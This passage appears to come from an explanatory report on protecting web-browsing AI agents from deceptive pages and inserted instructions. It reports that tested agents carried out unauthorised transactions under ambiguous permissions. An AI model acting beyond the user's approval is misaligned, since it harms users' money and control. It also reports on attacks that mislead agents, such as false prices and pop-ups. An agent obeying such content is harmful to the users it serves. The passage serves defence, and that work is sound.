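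Warning the agent has not worked reliably either. Telling agents to ignore pop-ups was ineffective in the 2024 experiment, and in *DECEPTICON* neither prompts nor separate guard models consistently reduced the harm. Filters have done better against inserted instructions, although a filter that looks for commands may still miss a false price. Anthropic reports that its improved safeguards cut the success rate of an adaptive attacker against Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser from 8.0% to 1.4%.

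Limiting what the agent can do reduces the damage when its observations are false. In workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, OpenAI tested a policy that requires the user's approval before certain consequential actions. The policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. The user may know something the page does not show. But if the agent misreads a non-refundable room as refundable and describes it that way, the user will approve the wrong booking. The approval request should therefore include the original terms.

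Authentication and independent checks also help these agents, with the same limits as for cameras. An encrypted connection proves that a page came from the hotel's website, but a guest's review on that page may still be dishonest. Checking the list of bookings reveals a failed payment, unless a dishonest site controls both pages. A bank record of the payment is harder for the site to falsify, but it shows only that the money has left the account, so the agent may have to ask the hotel directly whether there is a room.
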